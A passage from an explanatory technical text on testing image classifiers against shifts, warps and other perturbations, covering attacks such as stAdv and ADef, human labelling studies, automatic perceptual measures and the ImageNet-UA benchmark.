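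*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested a transformer called XCiT on ImageNet with a grid of 169 shifts. Whole-pixel shifts went up to 6 pixels in each direction, and half-pixel shifts up to 3. The paper compared the ordinary network with two modified versions. One uses adaptive sampling, which selects the values to keep based on the values themselves, so the selection moves with the image. The other, the paper's own alias-free design, filters out detail too fine for the next layer to represent.

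| XCiT-Small | Unaltered | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

Adaptive sampling gives complete protection against whole-pixel shifts but not against half-pixel ones, so a test limited to whole-pixel shifts would have missed this weakness. The alias-free network did well on both, but it took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the ordinary network.

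These shifts were cyclic, so pixels leaving one side of the image reappear on the other. A real camera that turns slightly loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. A tester can imitate this by cutting slightly different crops from a larger photograph, which also avoids having to fill the edges. The alias-free network also beat the other transformers on these crop-based shifts, though its mathematical guarantee does not cover them.

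Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, used such crops to test larger pretrained models on 1,000 ImageNet images. DINOv2 is a Meta model that learned from unlabelled images, and OpenCLIP is an open version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. AFC is an older type of network redesigned to avoid aliasing. The table shows how often the predicted class survived the worst shift of each size:

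| Model | Clean accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 78.2% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 74.6% | 65.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 89.8% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 88.5% | 84.2% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 97.3% | 93.7% | 87.7% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 89.5% |

The last three columns measure whether the answer stayed the same, right or wrong, so they are not robust accuracies. Even so, a one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's answer on 6.5% of images. OpenCLIP was no steadier than the much older ResNet-50, so a huge training set does not guarantee stability.

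The models' internal descriptions of the images changed more often than their answers. When Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2's output to find the closest match for each image among 1,300 pictures of the same class, a one-pixel shift could change the match for about 38% of images. This matters for an image search service, but many of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar to the image, so a different match is not necessarily an error.

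Crop selection is a defence that needs no retraining. It scores every smaller crop of the image with a fixed formula and classifies only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, most of the same crops are still in the image, so the same one usually scores highest. Even a random filter works as the formula, since it does not have to find the object. An attacker who can also change pixel values might be able to make a different crop score highest.

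Rotation still seems to be harder for models than shifting. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models was 46.0% accurate on shifted images and 30.1% on rotated ones. A large SigLIP 2 model, a newer relative of CLIP, scored 62.4% and 58.6%. These are not worst-case results, and neither this study nor the two on shifts repeated Engstrom and colleagues' combined search.

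### Deformation fields

Rotations and shifts move the whole image as one piece, while a warp can move each part differently, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched. A deformation field describes the warp by listing one small displacement for every pixel position. If all the displacements are equal, the warp is a plain shift.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack of this kind called stAdv. For each pixel in the new image, the field gives the position (u, v) in the original from which to take its value. That position usually lies between pixels, so stAdv uses bilinear interpolation, which mixes the four nearest pixels q:

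x′(p) = Σ x(q) · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

If the position is a quarter of the way along the line from a pixel with a value of 200 to its right-hand neighbour with a value of 100, the result is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 100 = 175.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixel positions, so the field that warps it contains 2,048 numbers, two for each position. A grid search can't cover that many combinations, so attacks that use warps go back to using gradients.

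Like ABBA's free blur kernels, a completely free field could produce something close to pixel noise. To discourage this, stAdv looks for the field f that minimizes

L_adv(x, f) + 0.05 · L_flow(f)

L_adv measures how far the model is from predicting the wrong class the attacker wants. L_flow, the smoothness penalty, adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels. Two neighbours that both move one pixel to the right add nothing to it, but if only one of them moves, they add 1.

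The penalty limits how unevenly the image may stretch, but not how far it may move. For example, shifting the whole image by 10 pixels adds no penalty. The attack therefore has no fixed perturbation budget, and its success rates do not measure how much warping a model can withstand.

### What stAdv and ADef found

Xiao and colleagues' attack made ordinary networks predict the chosen wrong class on more than 99.9% of MNIST images and about 99% of CIFAR-10 images. Against networks adversarially trained with PGD, it succeeded on 28–50% of MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 49.2% of images with a small adversarially trained ResNet and 31.6% with a much larger WideResNet trained the same way. A strong pixel attack limited to 8/255 succeeded on 21.4% and 13.9%, respectively.

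The paper does not make clear whether the attack used the gradients of the defended networks or reused images built against ordinary ones. If it reused them, an attacker with full knowledge of the defense would probably do better. Such knowledge made a large difference in another of the paper's experiments. Averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels before classification restored accuracy to about 50% on images already warped by stAdv, but an attack that took the averaging into account succeeded nearly every time.

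Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, did set a budget. They measured a warp by the largest distance that any pixel moves, and counted an attack as successful only if this was at most 3 pixels. ADef works as follows:

1. Measure the gap between the model's score for the true class and its score for a wrong one.
2. Compute how much a small movement at each position would narrow the gap.
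3. Choose the field with the smallest total squared displacement that should close the gap, assuming that these effects simply add up.
4. Smooth the field by averaging nearby displacements, and rescale it so that it should still close the gap.
5. Warp the image, and repeat until the model makes an error.

Suppose the gap is 2 and only two positions matter. Moving the first by one pixel narrows the gap by 3, and moving the second by one pixel narrows it by 1. Without smoothing, ADef moves them by 0.6 and 0.2 pixels, which closes the gap because 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2. Movement has no effect where neighbouring pixels all have the same value, so the displacements concentrate along edges.

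| Network | Success within 3 pixels | Average largest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two networks | 99.9% and 99.5% | 1.20 and 1.08 pixels |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 98.9% | 0.60 pixels |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.56 pixels |

On ImageNet, a typical successful warp moved pixels by little more than half a pixel at most, but it changed some pixel values by about 50/255, over ten times the usual L∞ budget.

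Smoother warps are harder to use as attacks. When Alaifari and colleagues spread the smoothing over a much wider area, the attack's success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 98.9% to 67.5%, and the average displacement roughly doubled. A tester therefore has to report the smoothing as well as the displacement limit.

ADef fooled defended MNIST networks on only 6.7% and 20.4% of images when they were trained with PGD, but on 54.2% and 45.1% when they were trained on ADef's own warps. This result is puzzling, but it may be because ADef stops almost as soon as the model makes an error, so it produces only mild examples to train on.

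ADef may also have missed errors within its own limit. In Engstrom and colleagues' test, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction reduced a PGD-trained MNIST network's accuracy to 34.1%, and about half of the shifts in their grid would meet ADef's limit. The ADef tests used different networks, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a tester who uses a warp attack should also try plain shifts, since they take little compute and a gradient search can miss them.

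The two kinds of budget also allow very different changes. Rotating a 299-pixel-wide image by one degree moves its corners 3.7 pixels, which exceeds ADef's limit, while Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees.

Recent tests of warping have mostly used preset distortions. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six CLIP and DINOv2 models on nine common image edits, including an elastic distortion. They measured how much each edit, at five strengths, changed each model's internal representation of an image. Transformers' representations changed less than those of similarly sized ResNets under all nine edits, but a test with preset distortions cannot show how a warp designed against a particular model would affect it.

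### When a warp changes a digit

A handwritten 4 in an MNIST image 28 pixels wide might have an open top, with a gap of 4 pixels between its two upper tips.

| Change | Largest movement of the strokes | What people would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| A slight ripple along the strokes | 0.5 pixels | The same 4, with no visible change |
| A shift of the whole digit | 3 pixels | A 4 that is slightly off-centre |
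| A rotation by 20 degrees | 3.5 pixels, for a tip 10 pixels from the centre | A tilted 4 |
| Bending the two tips together | 2 pixels | A 9 |

The warp that changes the label moves the strokes less than the harmless shift and rotation do. A 3-pixel limit allows this warp, and a smoothness penalty may not prevent it, because the strokes can bend gradually. Lowering the limit to 1 pixel would keep this 4 open but also exclude most of the shifts a digit classifier should handle. It is better to set separate limits for whole-image movements and local warps.

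Alaifari and colleagues noticed that the top of a 4 in one of their attacked images had curved to look more like a 9. They also warped a 9 separately for each of the other digits, until the network classified it as that digit. The 4 required a displacement of only 0.57 pixels, while the other digits required between 1.15 and 2.53.

In a photograph 299 pixels wide, 3 pixels are 1% of the width, so a warp of that size is unlikely to make a dog look like a cat. It could still change the correct answer if the task depends on a small detail, such as a digit on a distant meter.

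Warps can also be hard to notice in photographs. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference. They did not have to say what the pictures showed, so the study supports the claim that the warps looked realistic but did not directly test whether the original labels still applied.

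## Checking that people still see the same object

An error on a visibly altered image counts only if the alteration hasn't changed the true label. Xiao and colleagues' realism test could not establish that, so a tester has to ask people about the labels directly.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, express this condition in terms of people's answers. Let P_H(y | x) be the share of viewers who give image x the label y. An altered image x′ counts as a successful attack on a classifier f only if

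argmax P_H(y | x′) = argmax P_H(y | x), and f(x′) ≠ argmax P_H(y | x′)

The viewers' most common answer must be the same before and after the change, and the classifier must give the altered image a different label. Fazlija and colleagues also require that the classifier labeled the original correctly and that people find the altered image about as realistic as an unaltered one. A test of visible changes can drop the last requirement.

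Suppose that an attack fools a model on 40 of 100 test images, but viewers give 10 of those 40 a new label. Only the other 30 count as errors, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 70%. It could be lower, because a milder change to the 10 relabeled images might have fooled the model without altering the label. The tester should rerun the attack on those 10 images with a smaller budget.

Viewers should also label a sample of the 60 images on which the model kept its answer. If they see a new class in some of them, the model has made the invariance-based error that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST.

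### The question put to viewers

Studies of altered images have asked people at least four different questions:

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Which of these two images is the original? | Whether people can spot the change in a comparison |
| Has this image been altered? | Whether the image looks suspicious by itself |
| Is this the same object as before? | Whether people can match the object across the change |
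| What does this image show? | Whether the label has survived |

Only the last one tests the label directly. A viewer may spot every alteration and still name every object correctly.

In *Catastrophic Child's Play* (2019), Ho, Leung and colleagues showed how much the wording matters. They flew a drone around 460 objects from 23 ImageNet classes, such as telephones, hats and toasters, stopping at eight positions per object and taking 30 photographs at each. Photographs from one stop differ only because the hovering drone shook slightly, while those from different stops show the object in different poses.

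The viewers, whom the researchers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, went through these steps:

1. Look at a photograph for 750 milliseconds and memorise it.
2. Count the dots of one colour in a small grid, which makes it harder to rely on a fresh impression of fine detail.
3. Look at a second photograph for 750 milliseconds.
4. Say whether it is the same image or, in another version of the experiment, whether it shows the same object.

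To check the viewers, Ho and colleagues used an identical second photograph in 15% of trials and a photograph of a different object in another 15%. They excluded anyone who accepted more than 10% of the different objects or fewer than 90% of the identical images. Three people judged each pair, and Ho and colleagues used the majority answer.

| Second photograph | "Same image" | "Same object" |
|---|---|---|
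| Identical | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Camera shake | 72.4% | 91.6% |
| Different pose | 7.5% | 81.5% |
| Different object | 0.2% | 1.0% |

People didn't notice most of the camera shake. They nearly always noticed a change of pose, but it seldom stopped them from recognising the object. Ho and colleagues call the first kind of change indistinguishable and the second semantically indistinguishable, and they argue that semantic indistinguishability is the right standard for object recognition.

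They then gave three networks the photographs that people had accepted as showing the same object. After training on ImageNet, the networks averaged 73.7% accuracy under camera shake and 47.2% on new poses. When the researchers picked the most damaging of five photographs each time, accuracy fell to 51.3% and 33.0%. Training on drone photographs of other objects from every side helped more than any defence algorithm, raising average accuracy to 87.1% under camera shake and 79.1% on new poses. The networks date from 2015 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

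The "same object" question is also easier than the classifier's task. Someone who has just seen a telephone from the front may accept a view of its back because the colour and size match, while the classifier is given only the back view. Ho and colleagues assume that their viewers could have named the objects. A stricter test would show each photograph to people who have not seen the others and ask them to name the object.

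### Answer choices and viewing time

Viewers can name the object freely or choose from a list. Free naming doesn't suggest an answer, but the tester has to decide whether "puppy" or "terrier" counts as "dog", and few people know all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A forced choice is easier to score, but the list can give the answer away. If everything else on the list is a vehicle, viewers can tell that a blurred shape with four legs is the dog. A forced choice also makes viewers guess when they don't recognize the object.

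*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) shows how guessing can complicate the results. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used PGD to alter photographs 224 pixels wide, showed each one for 200 milliseconds, and asked viewers to choose among nine kinds of animal. When the attack used an adversarially trained network and an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers did not match the original class, close to the 89% expected from random guessing.

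With nine options, guessing would produce 89% wrong answers, so we can't tell from the 90% error rate whether people saw a different animal or no recognisable animal. In a second experiment, Gaziv and colleagues aimed the attack at a particular class. Viewers chose that class 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing, so many of them did see a different animal. A "can't tell" button would have separated the two cases directly, and it would also identify the images that Tramèr and colleagues mark with ⊥.

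The best viewing time depends on the purpose. A short glimpse makes sense for comparing human vision with a network's, because it limits how long people can reason about a picture. Viewers should have as much time as they like when the goal is to establish the true label, since a mistake made in a fifth of a second doesn't change what the image shows. Short viewing times can also make the model look more robust than it is, because when hurried viewers mislabel an image, the model's error on it may no longer be counted.

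In follow-up tests by Gaziv and colleagues, varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. But Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images designed to fool ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time.

### Attention checks

People paid to label images online sometimes click without looking. Gaziv and colleagues mixed ten pictures of a blue circle or triangle into each session of 130 trials. Anyone who got these wrong was probably not paying attention, so the researchers used the errors to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the other results for this.

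A simple correction for inattention assumes that a viewer picks one of nine options at random in a share λ of trials. If p is the viewer's accuracy when paying attention, the observed accuracy is (1 − λ)p + λ/9. Someone who answers at random 10% of the time and scores 82% would have scored about 90% with full attention.

Fazlija and colleagues screened their participants more heavily. They used Prolific, another recruitment website, and invited only people who had said they were not colour-blind. Participants still had to pass a colour-vision test and then pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The main task included six attention checks among 106 images. Three were badly corrupted photographs that anyone should call modified, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded participants who failed two checks.

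Only 74 of the 128 people in their first study remained at the end. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the test with edited pairs, five failed the attention checks, and 16 left or had technical problems. Some of those who failed the colour test were probably just careless, since many did not choose "I don't see a digit" when there was none.

A labelling study can use similar checks, with a few easy, unaltered photographs in place of the corrupted ones. The tester should decide in advance when to exclude participants, based only on their answers to these checks. Excluding people because they gave altered images unexpected labels would remove the evidence that the study is meant to collect.

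### How many viewers and how many images

Several people should label each image, because one person can make a mistake. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among three people is right about 90% of the time, and among five about 94%.

Viewers often agree least about the images that matter most. *Defuse* (2021), which used human labels to find failures in classifiers, measured agreement as the share of people who chose the most common label. Agreement was slightly lower for images from the regions where the classifier failed than for other images. A tester can start with three viewers per image and add more when they disagree. If the vote remains split, the image should count as ambiguous, not as a model error.

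Adding more viewers doesn't make up for checking too few images. If a tester checks 100 successful attacks and viewers relabel none of them, the true rate of relabelling may still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce this result 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). In a test that found 2,000 errors, around 60 might then be invalid. As a rule of thumb, when viewers relabel none of n images, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, so the tester needs about 300 images to bring it down to 1%.

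The images shown to people must be a random sample of the successful attacks. Including failed attacks would make the share of images that changed class look too small, because those images are likely to be among the successes. If the test covers several budgets, the largest budget needs its own sample.

Viewers also misname some unaltered photographs, so a separate group should label the originals for comparison. Suppose people name 94 of 100 originals correctly and 90 of 100 blurred versions. The difference is not statistically significant, but the blur may still have made a tenth of the images unrecognisable, because the 90% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy runs from about −2 to 10 percentage points.

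Fazlija and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which the tester must show that any difference is small instead of assuming it. The tester chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance, for example 3 points, and claims that people do equally well only if the whole interval lies within that margin. The interval in this example extends beyond the margin, so the tester needs more images.

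### What people see at the usual budgets

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* tested whether people notice small pixel changes. Each of the 330 participants saw photographs of ten birds, in five versions each. One version was unaltered, and the others had L∞ changes of up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. People spotted most changes of 4/255 and more than 80% of those of 8/255.

Those participants had seen examples of altered images and knew what to look for, so unprepared viewers would probably notice less. The researchers did not ask which bird each photograph showed. The dataset has 200 species, so most people could not have answered, and a tester who needs labels for such images has to recruit birdwatchers. The study shows that a change of 8/255 is often visible at this image size, but not whether it changes the labels people would give.

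Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether people still gave attacked images their original labels. Their best CIFAR-10 model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team labelled those attacked images, rated their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that can interpret images, also labelled the attacked images.

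On average, the three people labelled 64% of the attacked images correctly. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images failed this test. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, so the attack seems to have produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest were ambiguous.

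Leaving out the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. So some of the gap between this model and perfect robustness comes from the test itself, but most of it remains.

The 10% human error rate that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for attacked images is less certain. The labellers' accuracy was about a quarter lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, which means they also misjudged roughly 11–15% of the unaltered ones. Some of these tiny photographs are hard to recognise. The estimate also assumes that people would be right about all 7,371 attacked images that the model classified correctly, which nobody checked. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three labellers from one team are too few to settle the question.

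Gaziv and colleagues used larger photographs and a larger budget. Changing every value in an image 224 pixels wide by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12. Their budget of 30 is about two and a half times that, and nearly five times the most that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows. Their 90% figure therefore does not mean that many images in standard ImageNet tests are invalid.

At the same L2 budget of 30, changes designed to fool an ordinary network had very little effect on people. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' observation that attacks tend to make images look like other classes only when they target robust networks. A tester who checks labels on images that fooled an undefended model therefore can't assume that the result also holds for images that fooled a robust one.

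### The dispute over self-ensembles

A recent dispute about a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" was partly about whether successful attacks had changed what people see. The defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise, and combines predictions from many layers of a network. Its designers, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, reported high robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 without adversarial training.

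Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the defence's designers had overstated its robustness. The first version of their report put the defence's accuracy under attack near zero, but the code contained a mistake. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. After 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255.

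Fort found the mistake and documented it in January 2025 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. With the limit enforced, a stronger version of his defence kept a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. He also argued that some of the remaining errors were not really errors. He showed a lecture audience the altered house and sea described earlier, with a short list of classes, and most people gave the same answers as the model.

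Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected the attack. The defence still did much worse than under AutoAttack:

| Test on 100 images at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Corrected attacks, best result for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Much of the improvement came from taking a plain average of the layers' predictions instead of combining them as the original defence does. This gave the attack more useful gradients, and the resulting images also fooled the original defence. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes had a recognisable meaning, such as one that made a cat look more like a dog, while others did not. They warn that recognisable changes are not evidence of robustness.

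Fort was right about the bug, but relabelling is unlikely to support the original claim. On CIFAR-100, the corrected attacks broke about 50 of the 100 images. To bring accuracy back from 14% to 48%, viewers would have to relabel 34 of those 50. Two images shown with a short list of answers are very weak evidence for such a high rate, and nobody has published a count of how many images viewers would relabel. The difference between 14% and Fort's figure of over 20% may also be due to the different versions of the defence.

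The bug would also have spoiled a labelling study. Fort found one change of 83/255, and people's answers to images changed that much don't show how they would label images changed by at most 8/255. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images and check them with a separate program. A tester should measure every change this way before showing the images to anyone.

### LPIPS and other automatic distances

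Human studies take time and money, so many researchers use automatic measures instead. The best known is LPIPS, the distance that Addepalli and colleagues used in training. At each position in each layer of a trained network, it scales the activations to a length of 1, so that only their pattern matters. It then divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, to keep large layers from dominating, and joins everything into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

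d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses this version. The original LPIPS also gives the activations different weights, learned from people's judgements of similarity.

A perceptual distance can measure different kinds of change on one scale. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, combined pixel noise with shifts, rotations and warps, which have no common unit. They proposed limiting the combined change as measured by LPIPS or by SSIM, an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

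There is some evidence that LPIPS tracks how noticeable a change is. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an attacked image for two seconds and asked which was the original. They collected about 37,000 answers on 14 kinds of attack, each at three strengths. People tended to pick out the original more often when the average LPIPS distance was higher, with a correlation of 0.84.

That correlation compares averages for whole groups of images, but a tester needs to know about each image. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures, including LPIPS, with people's ratings of individual images, which ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). For each attack, the last column of the table gives the rank correlation between people's ratings and the best of the 15 measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure put the images in the same order as people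 did, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

| Attack | Type of change | People's average rating | GPT-4o's average rating | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts all colours | −1.06 | −0.91 | 0.46 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | −1.67 | −1.41 | 0.17 |
| NCF | Recolours regions | −1.69 | −1.50 | 0.15 |
| DiffAttack | Edits with an image generator | −1.39 | −1.51 | 0.27 |
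| AdvPP | Edits with an image generator | −0.52 | +0.50 | 0.10 |
| ACA | Edits with an image generator | −1.16 | −0.63 | 0.14 |

The figures in the last column are upper limits on how well LPIPS did, and most are close to zero. Measures that compare whole collections of images did no better. NCF had the best score on Fréchet distance, a standard measure of realism for generated images, but people found its images the least convincing.

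LPIPS is even less suitable for checking labels, because it measures how different two images look, not whether they show the same thing. A small change, such as closing the top of a 4, can produce a 9. Turning a car around changes most of the picture, but the picture still shows the same car. Even the adversarially trained version of LPIPS that worked for Addepalli and colleagues may fail on other kinds of change, so a low LPIPS score should never replace a human label.

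### AI models as checkers

A model that can describe images seems better suited to the job because it can answer the same question as a person. It is also cheap. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study with 50 people costs about $293 per attack, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could rate nearly 3,000 images for about $4.90.

GPT-4o rated 96% of real photographs positively and 89–95% of the images from four of the attacks negatively. But it gave negative ratings to only 61% of the ACA images and 29% of the AdvPP images. On average, it rated the AdvPP images as real, while people leaned towards "modified".

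Neither GPT-4o nor the people in this study had to say what the images showed. Fazlija and colleagues' own definition requires the original label to still be correct, but their ratings do not test this. The gap is especially important for ACA, because they describe its results as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 64% for the average person. A tester who relied on GPT-4 alone would have rejected 56% of the tested model's errors as invalid, making the model look more robust than it is.

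Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may agree with people more often, but a tester still has to check this on the attack in question, because these models are also neural networks and images designed to fool one classifier may fool them too. The tester can have people and the model label the same few hundred attacked images and measure how often they disagree.

If they seldom do, the checker can sort the remaining images. People then need to label every image the checker assigns to a new class, plus a random sample of those whose original label it confirms. If they change none of the labels in a sample of 300, the checker has probably missed a change of class in at most about 1% of the images it confirmed.

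## Testing against changes the model was not trained on

A label check makes a test fair only for the changes in that test, and an attacker can use others. Most robust models were trained only on small L∞ changes, so a tester needs to know how much of their robustness remains against warps, snowfall or generated edits. In experiments so far, some of it carries over, but training harder against pixel changes can reduce robustness to other kinds of changes.

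### How ImageNet-UA builds its attacks

Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and colleagues introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark in an early version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. It measures how well models withstand changes they were not trained on. A 2023 version changed both the attacks and the scoring, so figures from the two versions are not comparable. In both, developers may train on any attack except those in the benchmark.

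The early version has six test attacks:

| Attack | What it does to the image | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Warps it | The displacement at each position |
| Fog | Covers it with uneven fog | The settings of the program that draws the fog |
| Snow | Covers small, randomly placed patches with snowflakes | The brightness and direction of the flakes |
| Gabor | Covers it with patches of striped noise | The angle, width and other features of the stripes |
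| JPEG | Distorts it as file compression does | The numbers that store the image in a JPEG file |
| L1 | Changes pixel values, with a limit on the total change | The pixel values |

Each attack starts from random settings, draws the altered image and computes how each setting affects the model's loss. It then adjusts the settings in small gradient steps; the tests used 200. This only works if gradients can pass through the drawing program, so Kang and colleagues wrote versions of snow and JPEG compression that allow it.

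The fog attack generates fog with a standard graphics method. The program starts with values at the four corners of a square and sets the centre to their average plus an offset. It does the same for the middle of each side, then repeats this on smaller squares. The offsets are random in ordinary simulated fog, but the attack tunes them to cause an error.

Elastic is a version of stAdv with a fixed budget. The attacker chooses a displacement of up to ε pixels in each direction at every position, and the program then averages neighbouring displacements. Averaging mostly cancels neighbouring displacements that point in opposite directions, so only fairly smooth warps have much effect.

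All the attacks aim for one randomly chosen wrong class. Attacks that aimed for any wrong class would probably cause more errors, so the reported accuracies are likely somewhat too high.

### Choosing budgets and calculating UAR

A budget of 8 means something different for a warp than for snow, so Kang and colleagues set each attack's budgets according to how well a model can learn to resist that attack. They measure this by adversarial training accuracy (ATA), the best accuracy a ResNet-50 reaches under an attack after adversarial training against the same attack.

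They chose the budgets in three steps:

1. Start at the largest budget that does almost no damage to a network trained against the attack. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, this means an accuracy within 3 points of 87%.
2. Keep doubling the budget until the trained network's accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people.
3. From this range, pick the six budgets whose ATA values come closest to those of the L∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (on the 0–255 scale).

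A model's UAR for an attack A compares its accuracy with the ATA over all six budgets:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(ε₁) + … + Acc(ε₆)] / [ATA(ε₁) + … + ATA(ε₆)]

The table gives the published ATA values for Elastic and, for illustration, the accuracies of an invented model:

| Elastic budget | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% | 402.3 |
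| Invented model | 84% | 80% | 55% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 250 |

The model's UAR is 100 × 250 / 402.3 = 62.1. If it were computed from only the two smallest budgets, it would be 100 × 164 / 169.1 = 97.0, and the model would look almost as robust as one trained against Elastic.

UAR is a ratio, not the share of images a model gets right, so it can exceed 100 if a model beats the ResNet-50. Resisting mild attacks also counts heavily toward the score. The invented model would score 41 even if it failed on every image at the four largest budgets.

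At the largest budgets, some images may also have changed so much that their labels no longer fit. For Fog, the ATA at the largest budget is still 64.7%, so the range presumably ended because the images had started to confuse people, not because the network had failed. Kang and colleagues report no labelling study that would show how many images this affects.

The benchmark's overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six attacks.

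### More pixel robustness, less of everything else

A network that Kang and colleagues had adversarially trained under the L2 norm seemed to resist Elastic well at small budgets, but its accuracy collapsed at large ones. Testing only at small budgets would have missed this weakness.

They trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, including a series with increasing L∞ and L2 budgets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against L∞ | mUAR |
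|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 4 (on the 0–255 scale) tripled the mUAR, so a good deal of the robustness carried over to attacks the model was not trained on. But raising the training budget from 4 to 32 cut the mUAR from 42.3 to 31.8, while the L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1. A tester who ran only the L∞ attack would have judged the network trained at 32 to be much more robust.

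Kang and colleagues suggest that training at large budgets fits the network too closely to L∞ changes. The loss of clean accuracy probably also explains some of the fall in mUAR. If accuracy under every attack had dropped in proportion to clean accuracy, the mUAR would have fallen from 42.3 to about 35.7.

L2 training carried over to other attacks better than L∞ training did. With a budget of 1,200, it gave higher clean accuracy and mUAR than L∞ training with a budget of 8, and it helped substantially against every attack except Fog. But the best mUAR, 50.7, is far below the scores of over 80 that networks reached on an attack they had trained against. Training on L∞ and L2 together raised the mUAR only to 50.9.

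Networks gained some robustness without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR by less than six points.

### The 2023 version

For the 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Maximilian Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues assembled nineteen attacks that do not limit pixel changes directly. They count eighteen of them as new, the exception being Elastic. The benchmark uses eight. JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor remain, and four are additions:

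- **Wood** lays a pattern of concentric rings over the image.
- **Glitch** greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bands and shifts the colours within each band.
- **Kaleidoscope** adds coloured polygons.
- **Pixel** makes some blocks of the image coarser than others.

The new score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy under the eight attacks, each at one medium budget. Unlike mUAR, it isn't divided by ATA and it uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a UA2 of 20 and an mUAR of 20 mean different things.

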